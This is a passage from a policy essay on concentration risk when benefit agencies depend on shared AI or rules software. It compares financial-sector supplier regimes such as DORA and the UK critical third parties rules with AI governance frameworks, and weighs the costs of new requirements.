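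The levels depend on how severe the effects are, how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them. A tool that could permanently harm ten people would therefore rank above one that could delay payments to 100,000 people for a month. That order is defensible, since the ten would suffer more. But the definitions don't account for how a large cluster of errors can overwhelm the staff who would reverse the harm, making it permanent.

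### How financial regulators treat reliance on a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm signs a technology contract for an important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already depends on that supplier or closely connected ones. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers. It also needs an exit plan.

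Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts. Supervisors combine the registers to identify suppliers that many important firms rely on, and can then inspect those suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including large cloud companies. No single bank could have drawn up that list, because each has access only to its own contracts.

The UK's critical third parties regime, whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025, works similarly. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. A designated supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind its services, test whether it could recover from a disruption, and report serious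 incidents.

| Rules | Do they cover fixed-rule software? | Closest provision to concentration risk |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly not | How often the agency will use the system |
| US memorandum on high-impact AI | No | Fail-safes for each system |
| US memorandum on buying AI | No | Contract terms against lock-in |
| Canada's directive | Yes | Contingency plans at the higher levels |
| DORA | Yes | Each firm's reliance on a supplier, and the whole sector's |
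| UK critical third parties regime | Yes | How many firms use a supplier, and for what |

Neither financial regime requires a firm to use two suppliers, and neither caps a supplier's share the way Medicare once did with its contractors. Both deal mainly with disruption, so a supplier whose system stayed online while it misread spinal scans might never have an incident to report. A benefit agency can also depend completely on something it didn't buy from a supplier, such as rules its own staff wrote or travel data from another department.

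Adapting these regimes to benefits would therefore require changing the rules as well as adding agencies to the list of regulated firms. The register would have to cover in-house rules and data feeds as well as contracts, and give the share of determinations that depends on each. Before expanding a system, an agency would have to estimate how many wrong determinations a fault could cause before anyone stopped it, and whether its appeals and review staff could handle that many. It would also have to report faults in systems that were still running. If Michigan had been required to tell other states about disabled people wrongly placed in its family-planning programme, those states could have checked their own systems for the same mistake.

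Somebody would then have to combine the registers. Suppose three states each put 200,000 Medicaid renewals a year through different products built on one language model. Separate registers would show three systems with 200,000 renewals each, while a combined register would show that all 600,000 depended on one model. CMS is well placed to collect this information because it pays most of the cost of states' Medicaid systems and could make reporting a condition of that funding.

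### Do the expert frameworks mention concentration?

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists 31 practices for accountable use of AI in government, and none concerns the share of decisions that depends on one system. Under one practice, agencies assess the "interconnectivities and dependencies" of the data streams a system uses, which an auditor could apply to something like the IRS warehouse. Under another, they identify the conditions under which they may expand a system. GAO worries that a system that works in one region may work badly in another. It doesn't discuss the possibility that expanding a system makes it more dangerous, even if it stays just as accurate, because more people depend on it.

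Thomas didn't mention concentration risk either when he recommended the framework for VA's disability claims in July 2026. But his testimony lists an update to the framework among GAO's continuing work, so GAO could add concentration risk then without waiting for a new law.

The National Academy of Social Insurance task force wrote about disability benefits. Its four principles are to protect claimants' rights, put human decisions first, reduce bias and improve fairness. Its five guardrails cover governance, procurement, monitoring, privacy, and tools that outsiders can understand and test. None of these mentions concentration, though several would reduce the damage it could cause. For example, the task force says AI should never be the ultimate authority for refusing someone benefits, which goes further than the PACT Act's aim of avoiding end-to-end automation. It also wants SSA to look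 beyond appeals for signs of wrong decisions.

One of its suggestions is a standing advisory group with members from SSA and the departments that oversee Medicaid and food assistance. Such a group could notice if one vendor's product was assessing the same person's income in all three programmes.

In *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits Releases First Report*, a task force leader warns SSA not to cut staff on the assumption that AI will fill the gap before the guardrails are in practice.

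### The case against a new rule

Delay already harms claimants. The task force says SSA's pending initial disability claims rose from 523,000 in 2017 to 1.216 million in July 2024, and the average wait rose from 110 days to 231. If a new tool would save ten days on each of 500,000 claims a year, holding it up for three months for an extra assessment would add 1.25 million days of waiting in total. The task force quotes a warning that "no risk is effectively stasis, and stasis has its own risks". But it also considers it premature to assume that AI will make SSA's staff more productive, so the delay might harm claimants less than a vendor's forecast suggests.

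Agencies are also struggling with existing rules. VA officials told GAO that the amount of law, policy and guidance on security, privacy and purchasing could make it difficult to adopt generative AI. The IRS couldn't document an impact assessment for two of five important systems, so requiring another form might add paperwork but little protection.

A rule that required several systems would cost much more. A second system that cost $20 million a year to keep up to date would add about $9 a claim at SSA's volume, but $400 a claim in a scheme with 50,000 claims. Small schemes might have to employ fewer staff to pay for it, and staff are often a better safeguard than a second system.

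A rule requiring agencies to keep rival systems could also lead them to treat similar people differently. SSA has spent years trying to reduce this kind of inconsistency among its judges, whose grant rates once ranged from 10% to 90%. Imposing the rule on SSA would undo some of that work.

These objections are strong against compulsory duplication, but much weaker against a duty to measure dependence and plan for failure. An agency can usually use its own case records to work out what share of its determinations passes through a system, and it needs a fallback plan for outages anyway. The government could exempt small schemes and tools that staff can easily do without.

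Publishing the results in full might help attackers, who could use a list of the most widely shared components to decide where to look for weaknesses. DORA's supervisors collect firms' registers without publishing them. A benefits regulator could do the same with technical details while telling the public how many determinations depend on each system.
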